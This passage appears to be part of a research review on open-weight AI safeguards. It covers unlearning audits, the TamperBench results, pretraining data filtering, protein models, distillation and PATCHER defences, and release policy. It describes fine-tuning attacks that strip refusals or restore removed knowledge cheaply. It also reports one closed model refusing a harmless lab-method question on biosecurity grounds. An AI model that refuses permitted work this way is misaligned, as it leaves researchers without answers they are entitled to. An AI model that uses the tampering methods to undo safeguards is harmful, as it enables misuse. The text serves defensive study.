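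The results also carried over poorly to the UK institute's own biology evaluation, where most tampering results on WMDP-Bio added little to what the plain WMDP-Bio score already showed about performance. Evaluators can therefore use tampering to find signs that an untried attack may work on the same questions, but they have to test any other task they are worried about separately.

### What an outside auditor needs

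Someone who can only send prompts and read the replies cannot carry out any of the six tampering attacks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues called this black-box access and found that outside audits of leading closed models had mostly relied on it. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access lets the auditor read and change everything in the model, including the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

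To audit an unlearning claim, an auditor needs white-box access and some background information from the developer. Fine-tuning can take weeks or months to set up well. An auditor who starts from scratch may choose bad settings, fail to recover the supposedly removed knowledge, and wrongly report that it is gone. Having the developer's code and settings reduces that risk. A description of the unlearning method and the forget set would help the auditor choose tests that the developer has not trained against.

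Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure on the developer's servers without letting them copy the model. Building such a service is still a research problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some outputs that look harmless. The alternative is to bring auditors to a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

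*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum. They carry less security risk, work on any kind of system, and show how the product behaves with its filters in place. That is a good reason to run them on every closed model, but they cannot establish whether a model has lost the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. An audit report should at least state what access the auditors had, as Casper and colleagues recommend, so that readers can tell whether the auditors searched for the knowledge without finding it or lacked the access to search.

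### TamperBench

Two teams can attack the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different settings. Hossain, Casper and colleagues built TamperBench to make such tests comparable. It tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so it complements the unlearning experiments but doesn't replace them. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

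For each pair of model and attack, the software searched through 40 combinations of settings. It kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while the model retained at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. The limit is there because a broken model can appear dangerous. When the search did not account for usefulness, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests, but its answers would probably have been of little use.

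Even with the limit, at least one attack succeeded on every model. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, including versions of Llama with circuit breaking, LAT and TAR. The 21 models had at most 8 billion weights, but early runs on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, and none held up against the full set of attacks. A defence called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 after tuning, but only against a deliberately weakened attack. A developer who had tried only that attack could have reported success in good faith, even though every defence in the same experiment left harmfulness at 0.82 or more against the full-strength version.

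This may partly explain why published claims about tamper resistance have held up badly. In their review of open-weight safeguards, Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report that defences survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the most durable one lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps.

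## Safeguards for models whose weights are public

Unlearning and safety tuning both start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and anyone who holds the weights can usually restore that knowledge. A developer who plans to publish a model can instead try to keep it from learning the material by removing texts on the subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach, called data filtering, by pretraining several models from scratch, some on filtered text.

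### How the filter works

The filter has two stages because checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take too much compute. The first stage is a simple text search for key terms, which O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks.

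The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise the unwanted biology. It checks the documents that the keyword list flagged and returns the harmless ones to the training data. A keyword list alone removes far too much, because a word such as "pathogen" appears in hospital leaflets as well as in virology papers. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

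The researchers used the classifier less than this design suggests. For the model with the strong filter, they removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. For the model with the weak filter, they did the same in the main phase and used the classifier only in the final one. Both filters therefore removed a lot of harmless text, and the results give little evidence of how well a more precise filter would work.

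Each filtered model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, as did a comparison model that used unfiltered text. The filtered models did no worse than the comparison model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They scored no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that does not show answer options side by side.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

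In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the paper warns that different tampering attacks could probably draw out more of these capabilities than the attacks tested.

Other filters have done less well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, which cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to guessing. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a filter did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts,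 which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it using information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the abstract.

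How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or what to do with it. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still help, because the filtered model would search poorly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

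O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep models ignorant by training them on deliberately false biology. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology made the models better at guessing answers.

### What 10,000 steps cost

Fine-tuning steps are a convenient unit for comparing defences, but they don't directly measure the money, time and skill an adversary needs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard costs less than $100 if the adversary already has suitable training text.

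A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the attack needed

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ weights) × (305 × 10⁶ tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The attack would cost a little over $40 in computing at the prices Maiwald and colleagues use. The text used in the attack amounted to less than 0.1% of the model's pretraining data.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the text to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly hazardous material would require scarcer expertise. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, so it overstates what an adversary would spend on text alone. It is also unknown how good the text has to be. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues, who include both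 of *Deep Ignorance*'s lead authors, write that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle.

### Protein models

Protein models are a case where the data is easy to get. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason open release is acceptable.

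Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly weakened the models on viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. In the largest filtered model, one virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the basic task of filling in missing amino acids.

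Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins then brought the filtered models level with the unfiltered ones. For the largest model this took at most $79 of computing, and the sequences are mostly public. The cost rose with model size, from about $15 for a model with 650 million weights, partly because larger models are more expensive to run and partly because they needed more data to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is tentative.

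Even permitted data helped restore the lost capability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the performance gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still performed better than the filtered one.

Harmful knowledge may also survive filtering. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, with several universities and research groups. They found that such knowledge may remain in the model's inner layers, and that common techniques can recover it.

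None of these studies measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues tested predictions about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk. Their results also apply less directly to language models, for which an adversary may struggle to find good training text.

### Strengthening a model after pretraining

Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, and if they find a mistake later, they may have to start again. Two newer methods are meant to provide similar protection in a model that has already learned the material.

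Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's outputs. Their first experiment, which bears on the wrapper hypothesis, showed that two models can behave alike but differ greatly in how quickly they can learn something. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a new network with random weights, trained to imitate the English-only model, was about as slow to learn Korean as the model it copied.

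This suggests a remedy: make a model unlearn something, then train a fresh network to imitate it. The fresh network copies the behaviour without inheriting the weights in which the old knowledge survives. Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the new weights to

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N,

where θ stands for the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to overwrite. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A higher α makes the unlearning last longer but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect data filtering on small artificial tasks, with 60–80% of the computing that retraining would have taken. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter must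 judge all of it.

Results were weaker on a realistic model, Google's small open-weight Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by nearly five points on average. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A large developer could use far more, but nobody has shown that this would solve the problem.

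The second method protects refusals rather than removing knowledge. Like TAR, it trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but it makes them longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the method, PATCHER, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The model then trains to minimise

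α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is low when the model gives safe answers and α, a separate setting from the one in distillation, balances the two terms. The model thus learns to stay safe both as it is and after the attack. Each δ serves for 1,000 training steps before the method computes a new one, which keeps the cost down.

After a 2,000-step attack on a model with 1.5 billion weights, 18% of harmful requests succeeded on one test with PATCHER, compared with 56% with ordinary safety tuning. On Llama 3 8B, more than half succeeded on two of three tests with PATCHER, compared with about 91% on both with ordinary tuning. PATCHER also became less effective as the attack dataset grew. When the attack used a different collection of harmful examples, 71% of requests succeeded on the smaller model with PATCHER, compared with 76% with ordinary tuning. This last comparison is the most worrying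 for a developer because real adversaries choose their own data.

### Layers, tests and staged access

In their review, Casper and colleagues argue for a mix of open and closed models, with several imperfect safeguards on the open ones. Open models let outsiders do research that a company might not do or allow. For example, the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the best available. Open models also spread access and power more widely.

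Data filtering, training for tamper resistance and tampering tests take place before a model's release. After release, tools such as watermarks in the weights and methods for identifying which model another descends from help researchers trace how a model spreads. However, ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can remove current watermarks.

Staged access is an option between closed and open release. A developer can begin with selected testers, or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer would usually not want to restrict customers' training data at this stage, because the aim is to see realistic misuse while there is still time to change the plan. A developer can also publish most of the model and keep some layers on a server, but an adversary may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much the developer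 would have to hold back.

Few developers report doing any of this. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned safety-related data curation, though sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance or staged access. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, and the researchers knew of no other leading open-weight model that had reported such tests before release. Developers may have taken unreported precautions, but outsiders cannot check them.

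### Is it enough to justify release?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It found that the result still fell short of o3, one of its closed models, and in biology added little to what other open-weight models could already do. OpenAI's case for release therefore did not depend on the model's safeguards surviving. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, another American developer, also released a model after a worst-case test.

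This argument is strong because it is based on what an adversary would end up with. If the strongest altered version of a model is not dangerous, it hardly matters that someone can remove the refusals for a few dollars. But the test is only as good as the attack it uses, and attack methods improve after the weights are public. Comparing a model with those already available also lets small increases in risk add up, because each release can raise the baseline for the next.

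Defenders of openness also point to what closed models withhold. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a common laboratory method removes human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, refused on biosecurity grounds, while the four open-weight models answered. A specialist scored two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and an older closed model, Claude Opus 5, at 75%. The test had only one question and one judge, but it shows that caution can keep useful answers from researchers. Aggressive data filtering could do the same in open models, and users could not appeal to the developer to relax it.

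On this view, critics should have to show how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Casper and colleagues agree that the added risk is uncertain, but they give examples of harm that has already happened. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have published thousands of text models with safeguards disabled. These cases are good evidence that people will tamper with models when it is easy, but weaker evidence about biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

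Others think safeguards inside the model are not enough. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to biological models, or to the data that would restore their dangerous abilities. Their results give some support for controlling data. Removing data on one group of viruses did little to a model's performance on others, and the model did not readily infer the missing information from the data that remained. Controlling data would be harder for knowledge that is already in published papers.

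A law or an export control could instead bar developers from publishing models above some level of danger. It would apply before publication, while control is still possible, and would not depend on guessing how much an adversary will spend. But a government can bind only developers under its jurisdiction. Both of the open models that scored highest on the biology question are Chinese, so an American rule would not have stopped their publication. Any such rule would also need a test of which models are too dangerous, and a tampering test is the obvious candidate.

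The disagreement is sharpest when the evidence is unclear, because wrongly publishing a model cannot be undone, whereas a developer who wrongly holds one back can publish it later, though researchers lose the use of it in the meantime. That favours waiting when the possible harm is very large, but it does not settle the matter for every model. Casper and colleagues accept that some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, and that keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.
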